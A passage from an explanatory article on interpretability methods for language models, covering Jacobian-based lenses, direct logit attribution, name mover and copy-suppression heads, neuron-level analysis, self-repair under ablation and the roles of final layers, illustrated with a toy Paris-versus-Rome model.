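The replication also found that on ambiguous text, such as a line of verse that at first looks like prose, the J-lens ranked Chinese tokens meaning "what does this mean" highly. This finding depended on Qwen's vocabulary, in which a single Chinese token can stand for a whole phrase. When the researchers pushed the state away from these tokens, the model got worse at working out the context. They describe the result as preliminary. An English-language model may well have the same concept, but the J-lens couldn't show it without a matching token. *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, the documentation for a collection of fitted lenses, describes an attempt to get around this limit for the same Qwen model. The method, called the template lens, compares each state with the directions for more than 13,000 words and phrases, including "ice cream" and "New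 Zealand".

*JLence* independently reimplements the method from its description and runs it on a Mac, using Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. Its Jacobians came within about 1–2% of the effects measured by nudging the states directly. This confirms the calculation but doesn't establish whether the words it produces are meaningful.

The method did badly on GPT-2. A self-described beginner compared the J-lens with the logit lens on GPT-2 small and medium, which have 124 million and 355 million parameters, by checking how highly each lens ranked the model's top prediction for the next token. On 60 new prompts, the J-lens did worse at all 11 layers tested in the small model and at 22 of 23 in the medium one. It also did worse on tokens up to five places ahead, where it should have had an advantage. The J-lens was first fitted on only 30 text sequences, but refitting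 it on 150 changed little. Skipping the first 32 tokens of each sequence improved its ranks in early layers about twentyfold, but it still did worse than the logit lens at every layer.

This tester also found that a lens can do well on such rankings by favouring common tokens. When the tester kept only the largest 1% of the entries in each J_l, the J-lens beat the logit lens at 7 of the 11 layers. But across the 60 prompts, its top-ranked token was always one of nine filler tokens, such as commas and spaces. These are often the correct next token, so a lens that ranks them highly on every prompt scores well without extracting anything from the state. GPT-2's last step has a similar bias, because it adds a constant to each token's score, and these constants have a correlation of 0.66 with how common the tokens are. Subtracting them made both lenses score far worse in early layers, but the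 logit lens stayed ahead.

These results are evidence against the J-lens as a predictor of GPT-2's output. They are weaker evidence about its use for finding intermediate concepts, because a lens that shows "Mars" when the model is about to produce "red" would score worse on the next-token test. GPT-2 is also the model on which the logit lens first worked well.

GPT-2 may be a poor candidate for the J-lens. Another independent experimenter fitted lenses to five small models, using 100 documents for each, and tried to change the models' answers to two-step factual questions by swapping the unstated middle step. The swap produced the intended answer in none of 22 cases on GPT-2 small and medium, but in 32 of 73 on three Qwen3 models with 0.6 or 1.7 billion parameters. The smallest Qwen3 model is less than twice the size of GPT-2 medium, so size alone probably doesn't explain the difference.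 But the experiment covered only two model families, so it can't separate the effects of newer training data, architecture and tokenisation.

### The R-lens and the J++ lens

The J-lens's noisy readouts in early layers could mean that these layers hold nothing the model could put into words, or that they hold something the lens fails to decode. The R-lens tests the second possibility. Software computes a Jacobian by working backwards from the final state, combining the sensitivities of one layer after another, and errors can build up along the way. The R-lens changes three rules in this backward calculation and leaves the model's forward computation unchanged.

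The first rule treats each normalisation's divisor as fixed. The second applies to the activation function in many recent MLPs, which multiplies its input by a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the input. The R-lens treats the gate as fixed, so for an input of −2, where the gate is 0.12, it uses a sensitivity of 0.12. The true sensitivity is −0.09, because raising the input also raises the gate, which multiplies a negative number. The third rule applies where the model multiplies two values it has computed, such as 3 and 2. Multiplying each value by its ordinary sensitivity and adding the results gives 3 × 2 + 2 × 3 = 12, twice the actual product, so the R-lens halves both sensitivities.

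With these rules, the matrix no longer gives the exact average effect of a small change. It comes closer to dividing each output among the inputs that produced it. The R-lens therefore gives clearer readouts than the J-lens but has a weaker causal rationale.

The R-lens's developers tested it on prompts with a known unstated concept, such as the intermediate step in a factual question or the correct spelling of a misspelled word. They counted how often the concept appeared among the top ten tokens at each layer. The R-lens did better than the J-lens on every model except the smallest of each of two types, and its lead grew with model size. For "The capital of the country where sushi originated is", the R-lens showed "Japan" at the token "sushi" from layer 2, while the J-lens showed it only from layer 14. Early layers evidently contain decodable concepts that the J-lens misses.

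The largest lead was on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a mixture-of-experts model with 284 billion parameters, which sends each token through only some of its MLPs. That comparison somewhat favours the R-lens. For this model and one other, *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* lists extra settings that the developers chose for giving the best readouts, while the ordinary J-lens had no such tuning.

The developers also ran an ablation test on 30 two-step questions. On nearly all the models, removing the R-lens direction for the intermediate concept reduced accuracy more than removing the J-lens or logit lens direction. This is better evidence than a readout, but it doesn't cover the most striking examples. The developers removed the directions at the second-to-last token of each prompt, so the test can't show whether the model used "Japan" at the token "sushi" in layer 2 or just associated the two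 words.

The J++ lens addresses a different problem. Some token positions contribute very noisy sensitivities to the average. The method sorts each layer's states into clusters, computes a separate Jacobian for each cluster, and combines the Jacobians using learned weights (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026, *Circuits Updates*). In practice, the weights mostly discard clusters that give poor readouts. The J++ lens also uses the R-lens's rules and filters out tokens that appear spuriously. The result is still one matrix per layer, so researchers can use it wherever they would use the J-lens.

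In Ayonrinde and Lindsey's tests, the method found intermediate concepts more reliably than either the J-lens or the R-lens. They call this work preliminary, and the learned weights bring back some of the fitting that the original J-lens avoided. A gain in such tests could come from translating the state more accurately, or from removing junk tokens that had pushed the right word out of the top ranks, which makes the lists easier to read but doesn't improve the translation.

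Developers of new lenses have so far mostly judged them with their own tests. WorkspaceBench is a benchmark for comparing such lenses, and *the logit lens zoo* (mischief, 2026), a guide to the many variants, recommends it as an account of the tasks a good lens should handle. The guide defines a lens cautiously, requiring only that its output be "somewhat human-interpretable" and "maybe causally relevant".

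## Dividing the final score among heads and neurons

A lens decodes the whole state at some layer, so it can show that Paris has overtaken Rome by that point, but not how much each component contributed. Direct logit attribution measures these contributions to the final score, giving each component the amount its own output added to a token's logit.

### Splitting a logit

Let s be the root mean square of the final state h_L, and w the token's row of the unembedding. Since h_L is the sum of the contributions c_1, c_2 and so on, the logit splits the same way:

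logit = (w · h_L) / s = (w · c_1) / s + (w · c_2) / s + …

Each term is one component's direct logit attribution. In the toy model, the attention head adds (4, 0) and the row for Paris is (2, 0). Their dot product is 8, and dividing by the root mean square, which is 5, gives 1.6. The same calculation gives the other entries.

| Contributor | What it adds | Paris | Rome | Paris minus Rome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
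| Starting vector | (1, 3) | 0.4 | 0.8 | −0.4 |
| Attention head | (4, 0) | 1.6 | 0.8 | +0.8 |
| MLP layer | (3, 0) | 1.2 | 0.6 | +0.6 |
| Late neuron | (−1, −2) | −0.4 | −0.6 | +0.2 |
| **Total** | **(7, 1)** | **2.8** | **1.6** | **+1.2** |

Researchers usually work with the last column, the difference between two tokens. As *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) points out, logits have no absolute scale. A component that added 10 to every token's logit would get a score of 10 for Paris without making Paris more likely. The late neuron increases Paris's lead over Rome by 0.2, despite its negative score in the Paris column, because it lowers the logit for Paris by 0.4 and the logit for Rome by 0.6.

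Differences also translate directly into odds. The head's +0.8 multiplies the odds of Paris over Rome by e to the power 0.8, or about 2.2, and the starting vector's −0.4 multiplies them by about 0.67. Multiplying all four factors gives the 3.3 found earlier. But a component that raises both tokens' scores equally gets no credit. If some part of a model determines that the next word must be a city, comparing two cities won't reveal it.

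The split is exact only because every term uses the same s, which comes from the complete state. If the late neuron had added nothing, the state would have been (8, 3), with a root mean square of about 6.04, and Paris would have led by only 0.83. The neuron therefore increases the lead by 0.37, nearly twice its score. Some derivations, such as the one in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026), leave out the normalisation. This doesn't change how components compare within a single prompt, since they all share the same divisor, but it makes scores from different prompts hard to compare.

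A head's term can be split further by position, because the head's output is a weighted sum over positions. Suppose the toy head gives half its attention to "Tower", which supplies (6, 0), and half to "Eiffel", which supplies (2, 0). "Tower" then accounts for 0.6 of the head's 0.8, and "Eiffel" for 0.2. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* adds up such shares over whole spans of the prompt.

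The same calculation also works on models that don't write prose. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) applies it to a transformer that places digits in a Sudoku grid. One head covers the middle three columns. When a digit is already present in one of them, the head lowers that digit's score for every cell in that column and slightly raises it in the other two. In an ablation that supported this reading, replacing the head's output with its average changed the relevant logits by 1.43, compared with −0.17 for a control.

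### Heads that copy names, and heads that suppress them

The best-known use of such scores is in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), a study of how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is Mary, the name that appears only once. Wang, Variengien and colleagues subtracted the logit of the repeated name from that of the correct one. The difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 examples, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 in favor of the correct name.

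To find which heads produced this difference, they used a form of activation patching called path patching. They ran the model on the original sentence, but replaced what one head sent towards the logits with its output on the same sentence with three unrelated names. All the other heads still received the original output, so the test picked up only effects that didn't pass through another head. (It did include effects that passed through later MLP layers, which direct logit attribution leaves out.)

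Only a few heads mattered much, all in the last three of the model's 12 layers. Three of them pushed the output strongly towards the correct name, and Wang and colleagues called these name movers. Their average attention weight on that name was 0.59. The more a head attended to a name, the larger the dot product between its output and the name's unembedding row, with a correlation above 0.81. These dot products did not account for the final normalisation. The researchers tried to correct for it, but the corrections were complicated and gave similar results.

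Wang and colleagues also tested whether the heads copy names in general. They took the state at a name's position after the first MLP layer, computed what a head would write if it attended only to that position, and decoded the result with the final normalisation and the unembedding. For all three name movers, the name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

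Two other heads attended to names in the same way but lowered the names' scores, including the score of the correct answer. Wang and colleagues called them negative name movers and speculated that they help the model hedge, since training penalises confident mistakes heavily. McDougall and colleagues later described this behaviour more generally as copy suppression. When the model is already predicting a word that occurs earlier in the text, the head attends to that earlier occurrence and lowers the word's score.

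Suppression can also help the model answer correctly when a head suppresses a wrong word. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, followed the same task through the training of several Pythia models. Early in training, these models preferred the repeated name for a period. At its worst, the 160-million-parameter model chose correctly between the two names only 32% of the time, while its general language modelling kept improving.

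The researchers traced part of this to a set of heads that copied the repeated name. When they replaced those heads' outputs with averages from prompts without a repeated name, the logit difference moved towards the correct name in all four models they tested. In the fully trained 160-million-parameter model, another head lowers the repeated name's score. At the low point, that head gave the repeated name less than 1% of its attention and made almost no direct contribution to lowering its logit. The head's attention to the name and its direct contribution both grew as performance recovered. Transplanting the mature head's weights into the early model produced 35 to 68% of the total improvement by the end of training, depending on model size. In this case, the head's direct score grew along with its causal role.

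### Neurons and what they write

An MLP layer's contribution is a sum over neurons, each adding its fixed output vector times its activation. If the toy model's late neuron has the output vector (−0.5, −1) and an activation of 2, it adds (−1, −2). Subtracting the Rome row from the Paris row and taking the dot product with the output vector gives 0.5 on every prompt, because only the activation varies. One can therefore list the tokens a neuron favours from the weights alone.

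Geva and colleagues proposed in 2022 that neurons help predict the next token by promoting concepts that can be read as sets of related tokens. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024), Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues found a large family of such neurons in the later layers of GPT-2 models. Some raised the scores of a coherent group of tokens, such as second-person pronouns or single digits. Others lowered such scores and tended to be in even later layers. One neuron made the model less likely to produce any whole number from 1700 to 2050, a range that covers most years mentioned in modern text. The researchers also found a few neurons that act through the final normalisation. Dividing the score with a fixed normalisation scale can't credit these neurons properly.

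Most researchers nevertheless moved away from neurons, because a single neuron often activates on several unrelated inputs. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by using overlapping combinations of neurons. Many turned to sparse autoencoders, separately trained networks that rewrite a model's internal state as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large learned collection.

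Interest in neurons returned in 2026. In January, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that explanations built from neurons can use as few units as those built from sparse autoencoders. In October, Cammarata went further in an informal essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that researchers had misread the classic evidence for superposition and could understand most neurons directly.

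The case for neurons depends partly on looking at what they write rather than what activates them. Shone and Dunlap give the example of a neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds "John" in two unrelated facts, one about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the other about who wrote the fourth Gospel. An automated description of the texts that activate this neuron doesn't mention John. Judged by its inputs, the neuron seems to mix computer security with the Bible, but it writes the same word in both cases.

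The sign of a neuron's activation also matters. In many recent models, the activation is the product of two numbers and can be negative, in which case the neuron adds the reverse of its output vector. The John neuron contributes only in this reversed form, so a list of the tokens its vector points towards would leave out "John".

Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They decoded the neurons' outputs with the J-lens, so this figure depends on how well the lens captures what a neuron writes. They also found that they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, though most of them represented concepts related to the fact. A factual answer's score may therefore have no single large contributor, even when each contributor can be interpreted.

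If the John neuron's activation and the final scale were the same on both prompts, its direct contribution to "John" would be the same too, so the score would not show whether the model had recalled a piece of software or a book of the Bible.

Goodfire, an interpretability company, studied neurons by tracing which earlier components activate them and which later ones use their output. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. On each run, they removed the weakest 92.2% of activations in the experts, the MLPs the model chooses from for each token. The model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose by only 2.9%. They also found that most neurons had a single role or one role that far outweighed the others.

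They then had AI agents run experiments on individual neurons and write short descriptions of them. Using only a description, a judge model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy, since most random text is unrelated to the description. In a harder test, the judge simulated a strongly active neuron token by token. Replacing the real activations with the simulated ones undid 73% of the recoverable damage from ablating the neuron.

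*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) checked whether this sparsity holds in other models by measuring how many neurons each of 23 open models had to keep per token, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it had to keep rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose with size in the three other model families that don't use mixture-of-experts.

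Goodfire's figure depends on whether one counts the model's shared expert, which processes every token and which the researchers left intact. With the shared expert included, inneratom-ai found that the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, or 12% if one ranks all the neurons together.

When a score is split among 286,000 neurons, the resulting list isn't an explanation a person can follow, even if each entry is easy to describe. The comparison between Paris and Rome may depend on far fewer neurons, because that count covers everything the model needs for its predictions in general. Neither study measured how many neurons are needed to account for the gap between two particular tokens.

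### Credit for the last step only

Direct logit attribution credits a component only with what it writes directly into the final state. In the sentence about Mary and John, the name movers get high scores because they write "Mary" into that state. They write "Mary" because other heads have already identified which name to ignore. Duplicate token heads, as Wang and colleagues call them, detect at the second "John" that the name has occurred before. S-inhibition heads read that signal at the end of the sentence and change the name movers' queries so that the name movers attend less to "John".

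The duplicate token heads act at the second "John", so their output there isn't one of the terms in the final state at the last position, and they get no score. The S-inhibition heads write at the last position and get a score, but they affect the output through the name movers' attention, and none of them was among the few heads with a large direct effect. A ranking by direct score would therefore show mostly the heads that copy the chosen name, even though choosing between the names is the main part of the task.

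Wang and colleagues found the earlier heads by repeating their patching backwards from the name movers, which measures indirect effects. A low direct score is therefore not evidence that a component was unimportant, especially if it is early in the network.

### Content that later layers erase

High scores can also be misleading. Suppose an early head in the toy model adds (10, 0) to the last position for the next few layers to use, and a later head removes it by adding (−10, 0). The two contributions cancel, so the final state is still (7, 1). But the first head scores +2.0 for Paris over Rome and the second scores −2.0, both larger in magnitude than any score in the table. The first therefore appears to be the main reason for the answer, and the second the main influence against it.

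Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found that attention heads in a four-layer model removed most of an earlier head's output from the residual stream. They tracked how much of each component's output remained by projecting the stream onto that output, where 1 means the output is fully present and 0 means it is gone. For one head in the first layer, the value stayed close to 1 through the second layer and fell to 0.12 after the third layer's attention heads. Six of the eight heads in that layer wrote in the opposite direction to the first head's output, and together they removed about 91% of it.

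They then subtracted the first head's output from the input these six heads used to compute their value vectors, but left it in the residual stream. Most of the erasure stopped, and the value after the third layer's attention heads was 0.91. The later heads were therefore responding to the first head's output, rather than writing in the opposite direction by coincidence.

On text from the training data, the erasing heads' scores cancelled about 61% of the first head's apparent contribution on average. The researchers also wrote four prompts to exploit the problem. One was "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", which the model completed with "bottom". Direct logit attribution gave the first-layer head a substantial share of the lead that "bottom" had over "top". But when the researchers replaced the head's input with unrelated text, its score barely changed, so the head can't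 have used the prompt to work out the answer. The same happened on the other three prompts. Other high-scoring heads' scores on the same prompts changed sharply when their inputs were replaced.

Janiak and colleagues recommend averaging scores over prompts with different correct answers, so that a constant preference for one word cancels out, and checking the results with activation patching. The findings about name movers and negative name movers do well by this standard. Wang and colleagues found these heads by comparing each head's output with its output on other names, which removes anything the head writes regardless of the names. The negative name movers' opposition to the answer is therefore unlikely to be just routine cleanup that happens whatever the names are.

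The four-layer study covered one head in one small model. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked for a related pattern across seven families of open models. They used cosine similarity to compare the directions of what different layers add to the stream. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors pointing the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. In five families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, neighbouring layers had an average similarity of around −0.2, and in some cases as low as −0.4. Layers further apart showed no opposition on average.

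If two neighbouring layers write vectors of equal length, a similarity of −0.2 means the second cancels about a fifth of the first. This is much weaker than the erasure of the first-layer head, but it happens on nearly all tokens. It also seems to depend on what the previous layer wrote, since the next layer adjusted its correction when the researchers changed the strength of one layer's contribution. The pattern was absent early in training and grew stronger as training went on. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that each layer writes candidate features and the next layer removes the inappropriate ones.

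A layer's attribution score may therefore include content that the next layer cancelled, so it is safer to look at the two layers together. How much this distorts the scores depends on the tokens compared, because the similarity covers the whole vector and the cancelled part may have little to do with Paris or Rome. The reversals were most pronounced in the first two-thirds of the layers, so they should distort the scores of the final layers less. GPT-2 and Phi were the two families without the pattern. But the four-layer model has a GPT-2-style design, and its erasing heads were two layers after the head whose output they removed, so comparing neighbouring layers would have missed them.

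## When removing a component contradicts its measured contribution

Direct logit attribution implies that removing a component should lower the answer's score by the amount the component added. In experiments, the score often falls by less because the rest of the network compensates for the removal. Researchers call this self-repair.

### Removing the toy model's attention head

The toy model's attention head scored +0.8 for Paris over Rome, out of a total difference of 1.2, so removing it should leave a difference of 0.4. But without the head's (4, 0), the final state is (3, 1) instead of (7, 1), and its root mean square falls from 5 to about 2.24. Dividing by this smaller number gives logits of 2.68 for Paris and 1.79 for Rome, a difference of 0.89. Rescaling alone restored 0.49 of the head's 0.8, since the other components' outputs did not change.

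Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, give a formula for this. If S is the divisor before the removal and S′ the divisor after it, then

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in the component's direct effect

The formula also works for the difference between two logits. Here S/S′ is 2.24, so the first term is +1.48 and the second is −1.79, which add up to −0.31. Rescaling magnifies the difference that the other components produce, which in this case still favours Paris, but it doesn't restore anything the head wrote.

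The toy head supplies most of the final state, so removing it changes the divisor far more than removing one head from a real model would. But even small changes to the divisor matter. Rushing and Nanda point out that if two tokens are 10 logits apart, a ratio of 1.02 widens the gap by 0.2.

Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured how much this distorts the scores of GPT-2 small's heads. They subtracted each head's output from the final state, redid the normalisation and compared the resulting change in the correct token's logit with the head's score. In the toy model, the two values are 0.31 and 0.8. In GPT-2 small, the average gap was 49% of the average size of the true change. They also retrained GPT-2 models to work with a fixed divisor, which made their predictions only slightly worse. In the retrained GPT-2 small, the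 gap disappeared.

### The Hydra effect

Later components can also respond to the removal. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied this in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family, using 1,209 factual prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". They replaced one attention layer's output with its output on each of 15 other prompts, and compared the resulting fall in the top token's logit with the layer's direct score. The fall was smaller than the score for most prompts and layers. They had expected it to be at least as large, because later layers would also lose information they needed.

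In their examples, a later attention layer contributed much more after the removal than before it. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when one is cut off. At middle layers, the later layers together restored about 70% of the lost score. At layer 23 of 32, a straight-line fit to the removed layer's direct effect explained 92% of the variation in the later layers' response.

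Wang and colleagues had seen similar behaviour in GPT-2 small and suggested that it came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. The study ruled out this explanation because Chinchilla was trained without dropout.

Removing a whole layer disturbs the model a lot, so Rushing and Nanda removed single attention heads instead, using ordinary text. They tested several models, including Pythia-1B on a million tokens. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair on average, but the amount varied greatly between tokens, from hardly any to more than the head's direct effect. When it exceeded the direct effect, removing a helpful head raised the correct token's score.

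They estimated that rescaling by the final normalisation restores about 30% of a head's direct effect on average. This figure is rough because it covers only the 2% of tokens on which each head had its largest direct effect, and because they limited each token's share to between 0 and 100% to keep a few extreme values from dominating the average.

### Heads that take over and neurons that stop erasing

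The clearest case of later heads taking over is in GPT-2 small's completion of sentences like the one about Mary and John. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed the three name mover heads, which write the correct name. The logit difference between the two names fell only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the combined direct contribution of eight other heads, which Wang and colleagues had identified as backup name movers, rose from 0.57 to 1.68.

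The two negative name movers also respond, because they have less to suppress when the name movers stop promoting the name. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall et al., 2023) attributes 39% of the self-repair in this task to these heads. The backup name movers work by a different mechanism.

MLP layers can do something similar. Suppose a head adds 1 to a token's logit, and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the head also stops the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. McGrath and colleagues found late MLP layers that behave this way, and at layer 23 these layers accounted for almost all of the response.

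Rushing and Nanda traced much of this to a few neurons at a time. For one head in Llama-7B, the neuron that responded most replaced at least 10% of the head's direct effect on more than 40% of the tokens they examined. The neurons that responded varied with the prompt. For a head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten that responded most on more than 16% of tokens.

These two mechanisms can produce the same pair of numbers, but they have different implications for the original score. With erasure, the head's score of 1 overstates its net contribution of 0.3. If another head takes over, the removed head may have supplied the full amount in the normal run, in which case the ablation understates its contribution.

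In real networks, both may happen at once. When Patrawala and colleagues removed a layer's output from the next layer's input, the next layer stopped opposing that output and, in some cases, began writing in the same direction. If it had only stopped erasing, its output should have been unrelated to the missing one. The researchers caution that this removal puts the model in a state that doesn't occur in normal use.

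### Zero, mean and resample ablation

The result also depends on what researchers replace the component's output with. They can use zeros (zero ablation), the component's average output (mean ablation), or its output on another prompt (resample ablation). Suppose the toy head's average output is (1, 1), and its output on "The Colosseum is in" is (0, 4).

| Replacement for the head's output | Final state | Divisor | Paris minus Rome, predicted from scores | Paris minus Rome, actual |
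|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros (0, 0) | (3, 1) | 2.24 | 0.4 | 0.89 |
| Average (1, 1) | (4, 2) | 3.16 | 0.4 | 0.63 |
| Colosseum prompt (0, 4) | (3, 5) | 4.12 | −0.4 | −0.49 |

Zeros and the average give the same prediction, because (1, 1) favours neither city. But the average keeps the state larger than zeros do, so there is less rescaling. The output from the Colosseum prompt removes support for Paris and also adds support for Rome, which takes the lead. Rescaling then widens that lead.

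Rushing and Nanda saw the same ordering in a head from Pythia-160M. On the tokens where the head mattered most, the divisor shrank in 100% of cases under zero ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 91% under resample ablation. They recommend either holding the divisor fixed or avoiding zero ablation. The choice of method matters less for some heads. In one GPT-2 small head, all three methods changed the divisor by similar amounts. Resample ablation uses the component's real outputs, but results vary with the replacement prompt, so researchers need to average over many prompts.

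*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) places all three methods on one scale. For a pair of prompts with opposite answers, +1 is the component's normal value, −1 is its value on the other prompt, and 0 is the midpoint, which carries no information about which answer is right. The first two rows of the table are at 0 and the third is at −1, judged by Paris minus Rome. In real models, zero and mean ablation fall at different points for different pairs, so researchers unintentionally remove more of the signal on some prompts than on others.

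Ahmad and colleagues asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the preference for the correct verdict. They set these neurons to chosen values and measured the response of 81 later units, mostly neurons and parts of attention heads, that write words related to truth or falsity. The response was roughly proportional to the change in 68 of these units, 52 of which opposed the main neurons' signal.

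A neuron that always writes −0.3 times the signal it reads can look like a backup that switches on when the main neurons fail, even though its behaviour never changes. In the normal run the signal is +1, and the neuron opposes the answer by 0.3. If the signal is 0, it writes nothing, and if the signal is −1, it supports the original answer by 0.3. Ahmad and colleagues argue that self-repair in general is the reduction of opposition that was already present in the normal run.

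The evidence for a proportional response is good within this task. Lines fitted to the responses at three points on the scale predicted those at two points in between, with a median error of 9% of each unit's range. On GPT-2 small's name task, seven of the ten testable heads also responded proportionally, all seven in the opposing direction. The general claim is less secure because the main experiment covers only one kind of question, with a one-word answer, and the researchers selected units whose output could be read as words about truth.

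They also found that rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the responses they checked. This is consistent with Rushing and Nanda's 30% figure, because replacing a value with one from another prompt doesn't necessarily shrink the state the way deleting it does.

### Freezing the later components

Researchers can separate these responses by removing a component while holding later ones at their normal outputs. If the divisor is also held fixed, removing the toy head lowers the difference by exactly its score, 0.8. If only the divisor can change, the difference falls by 0.31. In a real model, researchers can then let the later heads and MLPs change too. The change from one run to the next measures how much the newly freed parts restore or further reduce the difference.

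Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and froze the eight backup heads at their normal outputs. The logit difference fell by about another 0.6, so the backups' extra output was supporting the answer. This is less than the 1.1 the backups had added directly, presumably because other components could still change their outputs. Freezing eight random heads instead lowered the difference by 0.27 on average, with wide variation. In a separate test with the normalisation divisors held fixed, the backups kept about 80% of their growth in importance, so rescaling can't be the main explanation.

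A frozen run is also artificial, because the frozen heads keep the outputs they had before the name movers were removed, and those outputs don't match the rest of the network's state. The method shows which components produce the repair, but not how the model would behave in normal operation.

### Real redundancy or an artefact

Self-repair is puzzling because nothing removes a model's heads in normal use. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training may occasionally break some components, which would favour networks that can work without them, but they didn't test this.

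Rushing and Nanda also consider what they call the iterative inference hypothesis. Several heads may be able to do the same job, and the first to do it may also leave a signal that it is done. Removing that head also removes the signal, so a later head does the job. In support, they found that the backup name movers also copy names in ordinary text, and that these heads start copying names in the original task when given the state that the name movers normally read. But not every job seems to work this way, and Rushing and Nanda's informal impression was that some basic kinds of head show no self-repair.

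Self-repair appears to depend on which components are removed, so it is probably not just a reaction to an unnatural disturbance. Gong and colleagues compared removing the name movers with removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage. When those other sets were removed, the known backups did not stand out as the heads that grew in importance. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) reports a similar result for an image model, where compensation depended on what the removed part had computed rather than on the size of the disturbance. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that a search for the components behind a behaviour can return different sets depending on the inputs used, even though those sets do the same job.

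However, rescaling is a by-product of how normalisation works. Rushing and Nanda first assumed that self-repair was purposeful, but came to suspect that other cases would also turn out to be side effects. Backups also can't always be found. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) studies how models represent whether something is alive. It searched for a compact backup circuit after removing the main one and found almost nothing in four models, though the search could have missed a backup spread over many components.

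The two readings are compatible. Several heads in GPT-2 small can copy names, so the redundancy is real, but they need not have developed to compensate for one another's loss. It is less clear how common such backups are. Gong and colleagues tested 12 further cases, and in 11 of them the heads that became more important after a removal tended to be the ones that compensated for it, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12 (1 would be perfect agreement).

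### What the two numbers can support

The score includes anything that later parts cancelled, and the ablation result includes the rest of the network's response to the removal, so neither isolates the component's own contribution. McGrath and colleagues ask whether the answer should be attributed to the layer that produced it in the normal run or to the parts that would have compensated if that layer were removed, but they leave the question open.

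Removing components often still shows which ones matter. Rushing and Nanda note that a few components usually matter far more than the rest, so they still stand out when the model partly compensates for their removal. Components near the cut-off for importance are more likely to be misjudged, and a component may look irrelevant if the model fully compensates for its removal.

Backups are the hardest to find, because a backup that is inactive in the normal run has no direct score, and removing it has no effect. Gong and colleagues therefore look for heads whose removal has a larger effect once the main heads have been removed. In GPT-2 small, removing the name movers and their backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

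## What changes in the final layers

Researchers have also removed, reordered and decoded whole layers, which gives a broader view than testing single components. The results consistently show that the final layers turn the state into a prediction of the next token. It is less clear whether those layers only output an answer that earlier layers have determined, or sometimes change it.

### Deleting and swapping layers

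In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted one layer at a time from several GPT-2 and Pythia models, and separately swapped pairs of neighbouring layers. Without retraining, the altered models kept 72–95% of their original prediction accuracy. Swapping two middle layers did less damage than deleting one, so neighbouring layers can do some of their work in either order.

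The first and last layers were more fragile. Deleting or moving the first layer ruined the predictions, and so did swapping the last two layers in the Pythia models, though not in GPT-2. *Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a model that takes sound as input. Skipping its first layer lowered its accuracy by 65 percentage points on 40 clips. On one clip that the researchers examined closely, skipping the last layer stopped the model from giving a valid answer. The answer still appeared in the readouts whichever single layer was skipped, so on that clip the last layer was necessary for writing the answer out but not for reaching it.

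Lad and colleagues proposed four stages, based on their results and other measurements. In the earliest layers, attention goes mostly to nearby tokens, and the model joins word pieces into words and names. Up to about the midpoint, it builds up features of the text, but the logit lens shows very little progress towards the final prediction. In the second half, neurons that raise the scores of particular tokens become common, and the logit lens readouts start to approach the output. In the last stage, neurons that lower scores outnumber those that raise them.

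Lad and colleagues classified neurons from their weights alone. Neurons that raise token scores were most common about 85% of the way through the layers, while suppression neurons, which lower scores, were most common in the final few. The readouts kept approaching the output after the score-raising neurons became less common, in some models faster than before. The researchers therefore suggest that the last layers mainly remove features that earlier layers needed and lower the scores of unsuitable tokens.

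This argument relies mostly on timing. A count based on weights doesn't show how often the neurons activate, and it would be harder to interpret in many newer models, where a negative activation reverses what a neuron writes. The removal also doesn't always make the model more certain. In some Pythia models, probabilities measured with the logit lens became more spread out in the final layers. Lad and colleagues also caution that the stages overlap and describe averages over many tokens.

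### Early guesses and later replacements

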